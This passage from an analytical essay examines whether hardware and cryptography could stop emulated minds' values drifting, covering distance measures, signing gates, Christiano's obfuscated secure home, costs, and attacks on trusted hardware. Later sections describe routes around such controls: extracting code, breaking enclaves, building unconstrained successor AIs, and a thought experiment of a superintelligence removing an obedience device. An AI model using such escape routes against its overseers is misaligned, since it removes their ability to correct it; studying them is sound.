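the total change in strength as a fraction of the original total. Learning a language would alter a great many connections, because it adds thousands of words and links each of them to sounds, objects and situations. Suppose it gives a *D* of 2%. The learner's values might hardly change. Now suppose that someone disables a small group of connections that restrain cruelty or dishonesty, for a *D* of 0.1%. The machine would register the language as twenty times the larger change. Both figures are invented, but medicine gives some reason to believe that the location of damage can matter more than the amount. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You?* explains that in frontotemporal dementia, poor functioning of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, leads to dishonesty and disregard for social norms. Its other example is Phineas Gage,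 the railway foreman whose acquaintances famously said that he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod passed through the front of his head. Neither injury is tiny, but each did far more to character than its share of the brain would suggest.

Engineers could improve the measure by giving more weight to the connections that matter most for values. They would first have to know which ones those are, and the first emulations may well arrive before anyone knows. The formula also misses any change to the emulator, such as a change in the length of the time step by which it advances the simulated brain. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that too long a step can make neurons fire together when they should not. An operator could cause this by altering a single number, and *D* would at first be zero.

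Behavioural tests avoid some of these problems because they examine what the whole system does. Linssen and Koene, who both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the person whose scan it was made from. They propose two groups of tests. The first measures how often neurons in the simulated network fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, how closely the firing of different cells is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. The second examines the person, who might navigate mazes, name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, or recall events that only she would know about. The aim is to match the person's profile, not to score highly, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

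Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of such tests as necessary but not sufficient. No standard set exists for either group, and nobody knows which tests are necessary, which ones duplicate each other, or what score would be good enough. They also expect a person's personality, needs, desires and goals to shift simply because she has left her biological body, so they suggest testing directly after the upload, before the shift confuses the comparison.

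The tests are meant to check a new emulation against its original, so using them to detect drift centuries later would extend the idea. This is difficult because an emulated person's scores are expected to shift as she adjusts to her new life. If the machine compares her with her scores on the first day, it may count a healthy adjustment as drift. If the operator waits until she has settled in, the adjustment becomes part of the standard, whether or not it was healthy.

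Most of the tests also measure abilities, but the proposal needs to protect values. The Russian landowner could sort cards and solve mazes just as well after giving up socialism. Linssen and Koene include tests of social cognition and helpful behaviour, which come closer to measuring values, but a person can choose her answers. They acknowledge that people may fake good or bad results, and reply that tests can include checks for inconsistency and exaggeration. Those checks work best against someone without much time to prepare. An emulated person who knew that her freedom to change depended on a fixed set of questions could practise for a subjective century, and might keep giving her younger self's answers long after she had stopped agreeing with them.

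The remaining method is to start up the reference copy, describe a proposed change to her or introduce her to the later version, and ask whether she approves. She could tell a language course from an edit that removed her conscience. She could also judge whether the new features are good or bad, which Parfit says a count of connections leaves out. The Russian's plan gives this job to his wife, but Beck points out that twenty years would change her as well, perhaps enough that her own promise no longer bound her. A stored copy avoids this problem because it does not age between consultations.

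She depends on what others tell her. A successor with a thousand years more experience might know exactly which arguments would win her over, and might honestly be unable to explain some of its reasons in terms she could follow. She will object to a small lesion only if someone has worked out its effects and tells her. Her approval also reflects her own faults. A young fanatic would approve an edit that made him more fanatical and reject one that made him kinder. She may also refuse changes she would have welcomed after living a little longer, as many people come to welcome changes that would have appalled them at eighteen.

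### A limit on each step or on the total

Whatever the machine measures, its designers must decide what to compare each new version with. They could limit the distance between each version and the one just before it, or the distance between each version and the reference copy. If *s*(*t*) is the brain state after *t* steps, *r* is the reference copy and *D*(*a*, *b*) is the distance between two states, the two rules are

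per-step limit: *D*(*s*(*t*), *s*(*t* + 1)) ≤ 1%,

total limit: *D*(*r*, *s*(*t*)) ≤ *L*.

Let 100% be the distance from the man in the Combined Spectrum to Garbo. Under the per-step limit, the machine would allow each of 100 steps of 1% in the same direction, which together cover the whole distance. Steps in random directions follow the same square-root rule as random value drift. The effects of one step on another average to zero, so the square of the total distance is, on average, the sum of the squares of the steps. The typical distance after 100 steps of 1% is therefore √100 × 1% = 10%.

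Random steps only postpone the problem. After 10,000 of them the typical distance is again 100%, though the person would almost certainly not have become Garbo. At one step per subjective day, that would take about 27 subjective years, or ten calendar days at 1,000 times human speed. A per-step limit of 1% guarantees only that the distance after *n* steps is at most *n* × 1%, and this bound grows for as long as the person lives.

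The total limit is always measured from the reference copy, so with *L* set at 10%, the person can be no more than 10% away from that copy after a hundred steps or a billion. In Parfit's terms, a total limit protects connectedness, while a per-step limit protects continuity. The same difference appears when changes are limited by approval instead of distance. Sotala's imaginary woman, who edits herself into permanent bliss, judges each step by standards that the previous step altered. If she needed her reference copy's approval each time, the copy would compare the result with what she wanted at the beginning and refuse once she had gone too far.

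The drawback of a total limit, compared with a per-step limit, is that ordinary life uses it up. The person reaches a 10% limit in ten steps if steady pressure pushes her in one direction, or in about a hundred if the steps are random. After that she can move back towards the reference copy or sideways at the same distance from it, but no further out. She might have to lose something old for every new thing she learned. Because she can move sideways, two copies of her could also end up 20% apart while each stayed within 10% of the reference copy.

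Operators would be tempted to relieve the pressure by saving a new reference copy every year. This would turn the total limit back into a per-step limit with larger steps. At 10% a year, ten updates would be enough to reach Garbo.

A total limit on *D* protects values only if a small change in the brain state can cause only a small change in values. Mathematicians would express this condition as

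change in values ≤ *K* × *D*,

where *K* is a fixed number. Take the invented figures for the lesion and the language again, and suppose that the lesion, with a *D* of 0.1%, altered half of what the person ultimately cared about. *K* must then be at least 500. To keep the change in her values below 5%, the designers would have to set the limit on *D* at 0.01% or lower. Learning one language would exceed that 200 times over.

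## How a block built into hardware would work

To stop whoever controls the computer from removing a limit on changes to an emulated mind, designers would have to put the limit in parts that nobody can rewrite, or in a device whose secret keys nobody can extract. The designs range from a single modified chip to a cryptographic scheme that no existing computer could run.

### A chip with a blown fuse

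A forum commenter suggested the simplest design. A manufacturer builds a chip that can run an emulation, loads one person's brain state into its memory, and then blows a fuse, a tiny link that a pulse of current breaks for good. Many chips already contain such fuses. This fuse was the only path by which outside equipment could write to the memory that holds the mind. The person goes on living because the chip's own circuits still update her connections as she learns.

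Once the fuse has blown, only the emulator *F* can write to the brain state *s*. Nobody can delete the emulated person's memories or strengthen her motives from outside, and she can't do so herself unless the designers gave *F* a way to carry out her requests. If *F* is part of the chip's fixed circuitry, nobody can change *F* either.

Ordinary learning continues, though, and can still cause values to drift. A person on a fused chip could spend fifty subjective years listening to one preacher and end up with values that her younger self would have hated. The fuse ensures that she changes only by the brain's own rules of learning, but it doesn't limit how much her values can change under those rules.

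The designers must also decide whether outside equipment may read the memory. If it may, someone can copy her brain state to an ordinary computer and edit the copy there. The commenter proposed that the chip require her consent before anyone reads her, but could not see how she would verify that the copy was going to another secure chip. If the designers block reading altogether, nobody can make a backup, and she dies when the chip fails. This is less harsh for a fast emulation, because at 1,000 times human speed, a chip that lasted ten years would give her 10,000 subjective years.

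### Read-only emulators and attestation

A single chip may be too small to hold a whole mind. A larger computer could store the brain state in ordinary memory spread over thousands of chips, and the emulator in read-only memory, whose contents are fixed during manufacture. Every processor would take its instructions for updating the brain from the read-only memory.

The protection depends on what the designers treat as data rather than as part of the emulator. Suppose the emulator looks up the strength of dopamine's effect in a settings file. Anyone who edits that file changes *F*, even though the instructions in read-only memory stay the same. The designers would therefore have to put every such setting in read-only memory too, including the length of the time step.

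If the block were permanently fixed in hardware, the emulator's builders could not correct their mistakes. Makers of ordinary devices usually avoid this problem by letting a device accept new programs that carry the maker's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The same arrangement would let the builders of an emulator correct its errors, but it would also let whoever held the key change how everyone on those machines thinks.

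Nobody can tell from the outside which emulator a computer is running. Attestation is a signed proof from trusted hardware that it is running a particular approved program. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each device and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with it.
2. When the device starts, it computes a hash of the emulator, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes.
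3. A verifier, such as a city that hosts emulated people, sends the device a random number.
4. The device signs the fingerprint and the random number together.
5. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved emulators.

The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing a proof recorded before he switched programs. Attestation would also help the person on the fused chip, who could demand a proof from the destination before agreeing to be copied there. But it shows only which program a device is running, so a harmful emulator passes if someone has put it on the approved list. Attestation also has no effect on machines that nobody requires to attest, and this limit matters most for copies and successors.

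### A gate that signs each new state

A read-only emulator does not limit learning, but if nothing else can write to the brain state, it prevents every deliberate edit, even one that would remove a crippling phobia. A more selective design adds a gate, a small program inside trusted hardware that compares each new brain state with the reference copy and signs the new state only if it passes. The emulator loads only signed states.

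Suppose the emulator loads a signed state and runs the person for one subjective day. At the end of that day, the trusted hardware computes *D*(*r*, *s*), the distance between her new brain state and the reference copy, and compares it with the total limit *L*. If *D* is no greater than *L*, the gate signs the state and the next day can begin. If someone alters the stored data before the next day starts, the signature no longer matches and the emulator will not load it.

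Daily checks of this kind would need very little extra computation. An emulator with a time step of a tenth of a millisecond updates the brain 864 million times in a subjective day, and the check reads through all the connections just once. Better tests would need more. For example, if the gate required the reference copy's approval, the computer would have to run a second person for each check.

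A gate is much better suited to controlling deliberate edits than to controlling learning. If a person asks for an edit and the edited version fails the test, the gate can withhold its signature from that version and she can carry on as she was. But learning produces no separate version to reject. Suppose she spends the day talking to friends, and by evening she is 10.01% away from the reference copy when the limit is 10%. The hardware can either stop her or restore her to her state that morning. If it restores her and she has much the same conversations, she will fail again in the evening. A warning at 9% would only postpone the problem.

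### Christiano's secure home

These designs all need trusted hardware large enough to run a whole mind. *Secure homes for digital people*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how cryptography could make the trusted part very small. Christiano worries that whoever owns the computer could take an emulated person's code and run many copies of her in horrible conditions. He wants her to control what she sees and feels, and to be safe from unauthorised copying and rewinding. He is not trying to prevent value drift.

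She would live in a virtual home where she controlled every detail, decided how visitors' messages reached her, and could pause herself whenever she liked. Someone would then obfuscate her and the home together. *Obfuscation* (2026), the first of three posts on the website of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, explains that obfuscation converts a program into an encrypted one. Anyone can run it on ordinary inputs and get the ordinary outputs, but nobody can see its internal workings.

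Obfuscation works on circuits, which take an input, produce an output and finish, whereas a person keeps going for years. Christiano's answer is to obfuscate a single step of her life and use it over and over. Let *C* be the circuit that takes the current state of the person and her home, together with an input from outside, and produces the next state and an output. He wraps *C* in an obfuscated controller that contains a secret key. At each step, the operator gives the controller the stored state and an input, and the controller does the following:

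1. It checks that the stored state carries a signature made with the secret key.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It applies *C* to get the next state and the person's output.
4. It encrypts and signs the next state.
5. It returns the encrypted state and the output to the operator.

The operator stores the emulated mind's state between steps but sees only scrambled data. If he changes a single bit, the state fails the signature check at step 1. To make the emulated mind more obedient, he would have to forge a signature. He has a complete copy of the controller's code, but the key he would need is hidden in the controller itself.

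Showing that the key stays hidden requires a careful proof. *Obfuscation* recounts a 2001 result that no general method can hide everything about a program except its outputs. Researchers settled for indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs always behave identically, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Christiano leaves the security analysis of his controller as an exercise for the reader and jokes about how dangerous that is in cryptography. Other researchers are working on obfuscating long-running programs directly. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a class of programs with inputs of any length, using weaker assumptions than earlier constructions.

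Even if the controller works perfectly, the operator can stop running an emulated person, run several copies of her, or rewind her. By rewinding her to a saved snapshot, the operator could try a billion different approaches and keep the one that persuaded her. Obfuscation alone cannot prevent this, because an obfuscated program can still be copied.

Christiano therefore adds a small trusted device with its own secret key and a counter. The device signs each input together with the counter's current value, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if it carries the device's signature and the right number. Suppose the counter is at 500 when the operator offers the person a badly paid job, and she refuses. He restores the snapshot from before the offer and tries a threat. The device is now at 501 and will sign the threat only with that number. The restored snapshot needs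 an input numbered 500, and the only one that exists is the job offer.

The counter also makes backups harder to use. Anyone who wanted to restore her from an old backup would need every signed input since the backup was made, and would have to replay them in order. She can authorise a second copy of herself by naming another trusted device for it to use.

For people who doubt that anyone can build a reliable counter, Christiano describes a simpler device that holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. Each step of the person's life uses up 100 of these devices. The operator supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the next step. The controller hashes all this into a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret the operator must reveal from one of the current devices. If the operator rewinds the person and tries a different input, the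 string will be different, so he will need the second secret from at least one device that has already revealed its first. The drawback is that a person who received new input every subjective second would need 8.64 million devices a day, though daily batches would require only 100.

Christiano also sketches a version that replaces the trusted device with a secret held in a small quantum computer. He gives the idea at least 85% odds of working but says it is much less well supported than the others. Research on one-shot signatures, in which a quantum key can sign only one message, might eventually help.

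### What the cryptography would cost

Christiano estimates that obfuscating a program slows it down by a factor of around ten billion. He doubts that research will ever reduce the slowdown enough to obfuscate a whole person and her home, so he suggests ways to obfuscate less. One is to use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The operator could run most of the brain simulation in this form, and the obfuscated controller would only have to check and decrypt the results. Christiano guesses that homomorphic encryption will eventually slow a program by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

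The operator could also run the simulation himself and give the controller a proof that he had done it correctly. Christiano imagines that this might take closer to 2 times the computation of the bare simulation than 100 times. The proof would not keep her brain state private, so the simulation would need some other protection for that. Christiano would not be surprised if the whole design slowed the simulation by a factor of 2, but he also finds a factor of 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

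Recent work suggests that Christiano's figure of ten billion for full obfuscation may have been too low. According to *Obfuscation*, the running times of the most rigorous schemes grow faster than λ¹⁰, where λ is a measure of security that cryptographers usually set at 100 or 120. When λ is 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰, which is ten billion times Christiano's figure. The two figures measure slightly different things, but by either one, running an obfuscated person is far from feasible.

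Faster obfuscation schemes exist, but nobody can run them at a useful size. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced one very slow stage with matrix multiplication, which they estimate made that stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster (about 35 orders of magnitude). Decryption, a different stage, now takes almost all the time, and they still describe obfuscation as "far from practical". *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) calls the remaining running time "planetary", down from galactic.

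The cryptographer Boaz Barak, quoted in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is optimistic about the long run. He points out that researchers have improved other "almost comically inefficient" constructions by about 20 orders of magnitude. Obfuscation has also become more efficient. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes that in one early family of schemes, the obfuscated version of a program of size *s* grew as *s*^10.92, until researchers reduced this to *s*⁵. For a program of size 1,000, that is a reduction of almost 18 orders of magnitude.

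Security is harder to forecast than speed. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) warn that all current lattice-based obfuscation schemes, the main hope for resisting quantum computers, rely on new and non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes local mixing, which adds junk logic gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. It calls this a "wild and risky bet". A long-lived emulated person would risk more than most users of cryptography, because a weakness found twenty years later could expose every encrypted copy of her that anyone had kept.

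Ethereum researchers have independently proposed something close to Christiano's division of labour. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) describes a design in which homomorphic encryption does the main computation, short proofs show that the operator ran it correctly, and one small obfuscated circuit serves every application. Suegami and Bottazzi say that several components are still missing, including a practical way to prove that an encrypted computation is correct. The roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to build practical obfuscation, set a target of obfuscating a program with at least 64 bits of input, enough for eight letters of text, by the third quarter of 2026. Christiano's controller would need to read at least a fingerprint of the brain state, typically 256 bits, as well as a signature and a proof.

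Witness encryption, a related tool, may arrive sooner. It locks a message so that anyone with a valid proof of some stated fact can open it. Torpey (2026), in *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous*, reports on a preprint that claims to make witness encryption practical on an ordinary laptop, though independent reviewers have yet to confirm it. This would not be enough to replace the controller, which must use its key at every step without revealing it. A key locked by witness encryption would be exposed the first time anyone unlocked it.

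Homomorphic encryption already works, but it is slow. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that one encrypted matrix multiplication in BERT, a small language model, takes 270 seconds for a passage of 128 tokens, or word fragments. In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), classifying one tiny image takes 175 seconds on a single processor thread and 11.3 seconds on a data-centre graphics chip. If these networks have their standard sizes, the two tasks need about 75 million and 41 million multiplications. An ordinary processor core can do perhaps ten billion a second, so without encryption the tasks would take roughly 8 and 4 milliseconds. By this rough estimate, encryption makes both tasks about 40,000 times slower on ordinary processors. Homomorphic encryption would have to become 40 to 400 times faster to reach the slowdown that Christiano guessed, which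 was a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The table applies these figures to a computer that would otherwise run an emulated person at 1,000 times human speed.

| Slowdown | Where the figure comes from | Calendar time for one subjective day |
|---|---|---|
| None | No protection | 86 seconds |
| 2 | Christiano's hopeful case for the whole design | about 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | Upper end of his guess for homomorphic encryption | 1 day |
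| 40,000 | Rough estimate from the 2025 and 2026 timings | 40 days |
| 10 billion | His figure for obfuscation | about 27,000 years |

A secure enclave requires much less extra computation. It is a walled-off part of a processor that shields a running program from the rest of the computer, and processor makers already sell it. Because the enclave works on unencrypted data inside the chip, it can run most programs at close to normal speed. Anyone who wanted a hardware block soon after the first emulation would almost certainly use enclaves or something like them. In the economy Shulman describes, wages barely cover the rent on hardware, so even a twofold slowdown would matter because a protected worker would need twice as much hardware to do the same work.

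### Turning the design on the person inside

Christiano's home leaves the person free to change herself, and he wants her to have as much control as possible over her own mental state. A defender of the hardware block would want to use the same components to restrict her. Nobody seems to have published a design for this, so the one below is a reconstruction.

The main change is to put the gate inside the controller. After computing the next state, the controller would measure that state's distance from the reference copy and sign the state only if the distance was within the limit. The reference copy is too large to fit inside the controller, so the controller would store a fingerprint of it, and the operator would supply the full copy at each check. Neither the operator nor the emulated person could substitute a different copy, because its fingerprint would not match the stored one.

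If the brain simulation used homomorphic encryption, the designers would probably also change the distance formula to square each difference instead of taking its absolute value. Homomorphic encryption handles addition and multiplication directly but has to approximate most other functions, including absolute value. Squaring would need less computation because it takes only one multiplication.

The adapted design would also have to give the person less control over her home than Christiano does. He worries that an adversary might persuade her to reveal her source code, and says she might choose not to be able to inspect it. Under the adapted design, she may want to get her code out even if nobody persuades her, since a copy on an ordinary computer would run without the gate. The designers would have to forbid her to read the code and secure the home's software against her. Christiano fears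 that an outsider could find a flaw by sending trillions of malicious inputs, and a resident would have far more time and access.

Setting up the home becomes harder for the same reason. In Christiano's version, the person distributes her obfuscated home and hopes she has destroyed every unprotected copy of herself, because someone could obtain one and misuse it. In the adapted version, a surviving copy would let her escape the block, so someone else would have to supervise the destruction.

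Control over the person would then depend on who held which keys. Anyone with the controller's key could sign any brain state and so rewrite her completely. Someone with only the counter's key could rewind and duplicate her but not edit her. Someone with the manufacturer's key, which certifies counters as genuine, could approve a fake counter and then rewind at will any copy started with it.

Ideally, nobody would know the controller's key once the controller existed. Suegami and Bottazzi say that several parties can jointly carry out the obfuscation in their system, and that it stays secure as long as at least one of them is honest. The emulated person, the company that hosts her and an agency acting for biological people could each take part. Even two of them working together could not then rewrite her.

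But if nobody has the key, nobody can correct a mistake. The distance measure might protect the wrong connections, or the limit might be so tight that she could not learn a new job. The builders could give a committee an override key to fix such mistakes, but the hardware would then hold her to whatever the committee approved, and her values could drift if the committee's did.

### One edit from request to decision

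Suppose an emulated accountant finds that worrying about her friends interrupts her work, so she wants to weaken the connections that draw her attention to other people's distress. Her brain state may differ from the reference copy by at most 10%. It already differs by 9.6%, and the edit would alter her connections by 0.3%. The gate checks this distance and also requires the reference copy to approve any deliberate edit.

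1. The accountant submits a list of connections and their new strengths. The trusted counter is at 41,207. It signs her request with that number and moves to 41,208.
2. The controller checks the number and the signature on her current brain state, then decrypts the state.
3. It applies the edit to a duplicate that is not running, so nobody experiences the result.
4. It measures the duplicate's distance from the reference copy. An edit of 0.3% can bring her closer or take her further away, so the answer must lie between 9.3% and 9.9%. It turns out to be 9.8%, which passes.
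5. The controller starts up the reference copy and gives her a description of the edit. She asks how it would affect the accountant's friendships. The results of earlier trials show that people with this edit stop visiting friends who are ill, and she refuses.
6. The controller discards the duplicate and signs the accountant's unedited state, which now expects an input numbered 41,208.

The distance test alone would have let the edit through. The only consequence for the accountant would have been a drop in her remaining allowance from 0.4% to 0.2%.

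Splitting the edit into smaller ones would not help her if the gate always checked the combined result against the same reference copy. She also could not get the same effect by asking for a 5% increase in the strength of dopamine, because the controller has no instruction for changing the emulator.

She could still use her home to change her values. For example, she could set it to play an unpleasant noise whenever she starts to think about a friend's troubles. Over a subjective year, she might train herself out of much of her sympathy without submitting an edit for the reference copy to reject. The daily distance test would show only a little learning each day. To prevent this, the designers would have to restrict what she could do with her surroundings as well as with her brain, which would take away the control that Christiano's home was meant to give her.

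### How far anyone could trust the hardware

Trusted hardware has a poor record against skilled attackers with physical access to the device. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an essay on protecting both people and emulations, notes that attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware and that the field has not yet settled on a reliable approach. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial secure processors, including recent server chips. Manufacturers often promise protection against malicious software but not against someone with prolonged physical access. The essay accepts that no physical object can be perfectly secure and aims to make breaking in too expensive to be worthwhile. It suggests openly published designs, several manufacturers, inspection of the finished chips, and shielding.

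Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on what the attacker can gain. Breaking into a bank card gives a thief one account, but a firm that extracted the brain state of one highly productive worker could run as many unrestricted copies of her as it could afford, and edit them freely.

The adapted design would also have more potential attackers than Christiano's. In his version, the emulated person wants the hardware to work and can refuse to cooperate with an operator who tampers with it. In the adapted version, she and the operator may both want it to fail, and the operator has the device in his own building. A fast emulation would also have centuries of subjective time to plan their attack.

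A block on a whole population would need extremely reliable devices. If a million emulated people had one device each, and each device had a one in 1,000 chance of being broken in a given year, about 1,000 people would escape the block every year. The designers could split each person's key among three devices from different manufacturers, so that an attacker had to break all three. If the devices failed independently, each person's chance of escape would fall to one in a billion a year, or an average of one escape per thousand years across the whole population. Real devices would not fail independently, because manufacturers share suppliers and designs, and an attacker who has opened one device has learned something about opening the next.

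Splitting a key also doesn't protect the processors that run the mind. In an enclave, they work on the unencrypted brain state, so an attacker who gets inside them can read it without a key. Homomorphic encryption would let the processors work on the brain state while it stays encrypted, but at present speeds, 86 seconds of computing would take 40 days.

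## Changes that a block on one mind would not prevent

Even if the trusted hardware works perfectly and nobody breaks into it, it limits only one stored brain. An emulated person also affects the world through the programs she uses, the minds she builds, and any copies of her that other people run. All of these can change while her own brain stays within its limits.

### Whether learning and self-modification can be separated

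A hardware block has to allow learning while it restricts self-modification. In a forum discussion about limiting AI systems, one commenter doubted that there is a clear line between the two. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Engineers can separate them so that nothing in the data memory runs directly as a program. Even then, a program can read data and do what the data specify. For example, when a web browser opens a page containing a script, what the browser does depends on the script, even though the browser's own code stays the same.

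More generally, a fixed program *U* can act as an interpreter. It takes a description *p* of another program, along with an input *x*, and produces whatever that other program would have produced:

*U*(*p*, *x*) = *p*(*x*).

To get new behaviour from the machine, someone only has to change *p*, which is data. The emulator *F* plays a similar role for an emulated person, because people can follow instructions stored in memory. If she memorises the rule "never lend money to anyone who asks twice", she will treat her friends differently even though *F* has not changed. The commenter asked whether following or inventing verbal instructions counts as self-modification, and neither question has an obvious answer.

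Participants in *unchangeable code possible*, a LessWrong thread about AI, had fewer doubts that code can be kept from changing. One pointed out that companies routinely run programs they never alter and store the changing data separately, though this separation is weaker in AI. It is weaker still in a brain, where the connections that store a memory also do the computing.

Someone replied to the commenter's doubts that read-only hardware exists, so engineers can draw a border by deciding what to put in it. A mind on such hardware could still simulate a modified version of itself without becoming that version, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would think without wanting to kill anyone. An AI with its goals in read-only memory could work out what it would do with other goals, but it would judge the result by its actual goals.

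This reply works only as long as the original mind keeps judging. If an emulated woman resolves to do whatever an imaginary adviser would recommend, and sticks to it, her own goals affect what she does only through that resolution. The reply also assumes that goals are stored separately. An emulated person's values are part of her brain state, which has to stay writable for her to learn, and nobody knows how to identify the part that holds her goals and freeze it.

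Human brains are terrible at running other programs, which gives emulated people a protection that an AI might lack. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If an emulated person tried to simulate an altered version of herself by mental arithmetic, at one connection per second, a single time step would take her more than three million subjective years, so she would need another computer to run a different mind.

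Hardware can therefore set a clear boundary around the emulator, but a person's values can change without anything crossing it. A block still seems worth considering as a stopgap, as even the commenter who doubted that a clean boundary exists thought.

### Tools that replace an edit

The accountant whose reference copy refused to let her weaken her concern for her friends could get much the same result with a simple program. It would read her messages before she did, delete any mention of illness or grief, and send a kind reply in her name. The gate would not block the program, because switching it on would not alter her brain state, but her friends would be about as badly off as if the gate had approved the edit.

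A person can also hand over her decisions gradually. An emulated city official might start by using a program to sort housing applications, later let it recommend decisions, and eventually approve its recommendations without reading them. She may be as compassionate as she was on the day of her scan, but who gets housing now depends on the program and whoever adjusts it.

To prevent this, the designers would need a further rule about which tools an emulated person may use. They could allow only programs that work for reasons their author understands, and not huge machine-learning systems. This distinction comes from the forum essayist who expected not to scheme against the original if he or she were a faster copy, and who thinks an emulation should be able to write its own software tools. The rule would exclude many of the most useful programs, and it would still allow the accountant's filter,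 which might be just a list of forbidden words.

A rule about decisions would work better in the official's case. The city could require her to read every application herself. If her software had been settling 99 of every 100 cases, and each would take her as long as the one she already read, the rule would multiply her work by 100. A fast emulation could do that much reading, but the city would have to pay for the extra computing. It would also have to check that she read the applications and didn't just open them. The best evidence of that is in her brain state, so strict enforcement would reduce her mental privacy.

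### Successors

A mind that cannot change itself may still be able to build a different one. A participant in *unchangeable code possible* argues that an AI with no access to its own code could write a new AI with the same goals, and that this is only slightly harder than improving an existing design. Runaway improvement requires each AI in a chain to be able to build a smarter one, but the new AI need not share any code with the old. Another participant agrees that making an AI's code unchangeable seems useless if the AI can create an improved successor, and stresses the "if".

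Emulated people would probably meet that condition, if Salamon is right that they could design AI faster than biological researchers can. Their task would be harder than the AI's in one respect. An AI with an explicit goal could write the same goal into its successor, but an emulated engineer has no written version of everything she cares about. Like anyone designing a machine from scratch, she might fail to give it her values even if she wanted it to share them exactly. The forum essayist would fairly call this an unintended failure, but it would be just as dangerous as a deliberate one.

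The obvious further rule would put successors behind a gate too. The distance *D* could not be used to check them, because a mind built from scratch has no connections that correspond to those in the reference copy. The reference copy could still question the successor and decide whether to approve it, but she would be judging a mind unlike any she had met, mostly from its own answers.

A stricter rule would forbid emulated people from building any new minds. Legislators would have to define a mind in a way that covered the successor but not a spam filter. They would also have to apply the ban to biological people, because otherwise an emulated engineer could have a biological friend build her design. Both populations would lose most of the potential benefits of further AI research, including medical advances, for as long as the ban lasted.

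### An altered copy on another machine

One participant in the same thread imagines that scientists have put a metal box in the brain of someone vastly more intelligent than they are. The box lets them force her to obey, and it also controls her breathing and heartbeat so that she would die if she cut it out. The participant thinks she could still get free by replacing the box bit by bit with tissue under her own control. Or she might build an atom-by-atom copy of herself, with something she could alter in place of the box, and then kill the original while its box still worked.

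Making an altered copy of an emulated person would take much less ingenuity, because she is already a file. Someone could break into an enclave to get the file, or could have kept the original scan data or a backup from before the block. He could then edit the copy on a computer that has no gate. The person on the approved hardware would stay within her limits and might never learn that the copy existed.

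Shulman argues that businesses would have a much stronger incentive to pirate emulations than to pirate software today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of their costs. Dearnaley suggests in *3. Uploading* that each scanned person should have one vote and one set of human rights, shared among all her copies. This would stop anyone from gaining votes by copying, but it would not make stolen emulations any less profitable.

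Another rule would require every computer powerful enough to run a person to prove, by attestation, that it was running only approved programs. Inspectors would then have to supervise all large computers, including those used to forecast the weather. A milder rule would not regulate the computers but would forbid customers to hire any emulated worker who could not prove she was running on approved hardware. This would be cheaper and less intrusive, but an illegal copy could do the work while a legal copy provided the proof.

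Supervising computers would become harder as they became cheaper. Suppose the cheapest machine that could run a person cost $10 million, and the price halved every two years. After 20 years it would cost about $10,000, and inspectors who had started with a few data centres would have to check small offices and homes. The forum essayist similarly argues that a pause in AI development becomes harder to govern as computing gets cheaper.

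Some people would want inspection for reasons unrelated to value drift. One of the essayist's readers fears that people who enjoy power would fill private servers with emulations and do whatever they liked to them, undetected. The reader doubts that governments would protect the emulations for long, since emulations confined there could never threaten to overthrow anyone.

### A rival without human limits

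Another reader asked the essayist to imagine two competing companies or governments, A and B. A uses only uploaded humans, while B builds minds from scratch and abandons the human design wherever that helps. B's minds can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a human. They can also split into several personalities and merge again, do advanced mathematics by intuition, and write complex software almost without planning. The reader asked which organisation would win, and clearly expected the answer to be B.

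The essayist answered that A could win in several ways:

- Governments could treat reckless modification as a breach of a code on human alignment and regulate B out of existence.
- Emulated people might learn to improve themselves while keeping their values, at almost no competitive cost. A modest advantage at the start would then be enough, because most companies would adopt reasonable standards and would come to control most resources.
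- Emulated people might become intelligent enough to coordinate with each other, in a world where corporations had much less power.
- A small team of early emulations might take some single decisive step that removed the danger.

The essayist did not choose between these and expected the emulations to work it out.

How long a favourable start would last depends on how much the restraint slows growth. Suppose the resources of organisations like B double every four weeks, and those of restrained organisations like A double every *d* weeks. If A-type organisations start with *R* times as much as their rivals, the two groups are level after *t* weeks, where

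*t* = log₂ *R* / (1/4 − 1/*d*).

The table gives the number of weeks for three starting shares and three growth penalties.

| Restrained organisations' starting share | Doubling takes 10% longer | Doubling takes 25% longer | Doubling takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| 90% | 139 | 63 | 25 |
| 99% | 292 | 133 | 53 |

If the restraint did not slow growth at all, a 60% share would stay at 60% indefinitely. But if it slowed growth by only 10%, even a 99% share would fall to half in under six years. The essayist's hope for a modest advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the restraint causing close to no slowdown.

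The essayist guesses that human brains are rather inefficient and that emulations would lag behind other AI by more than a constant factor, so the gap would widen as both gained computing power. The essayist hopes that emulations could eventually improve themselves enough to keep up. A hardware block would make that harder, because many of those improvements would be changes it is meant to prevent.

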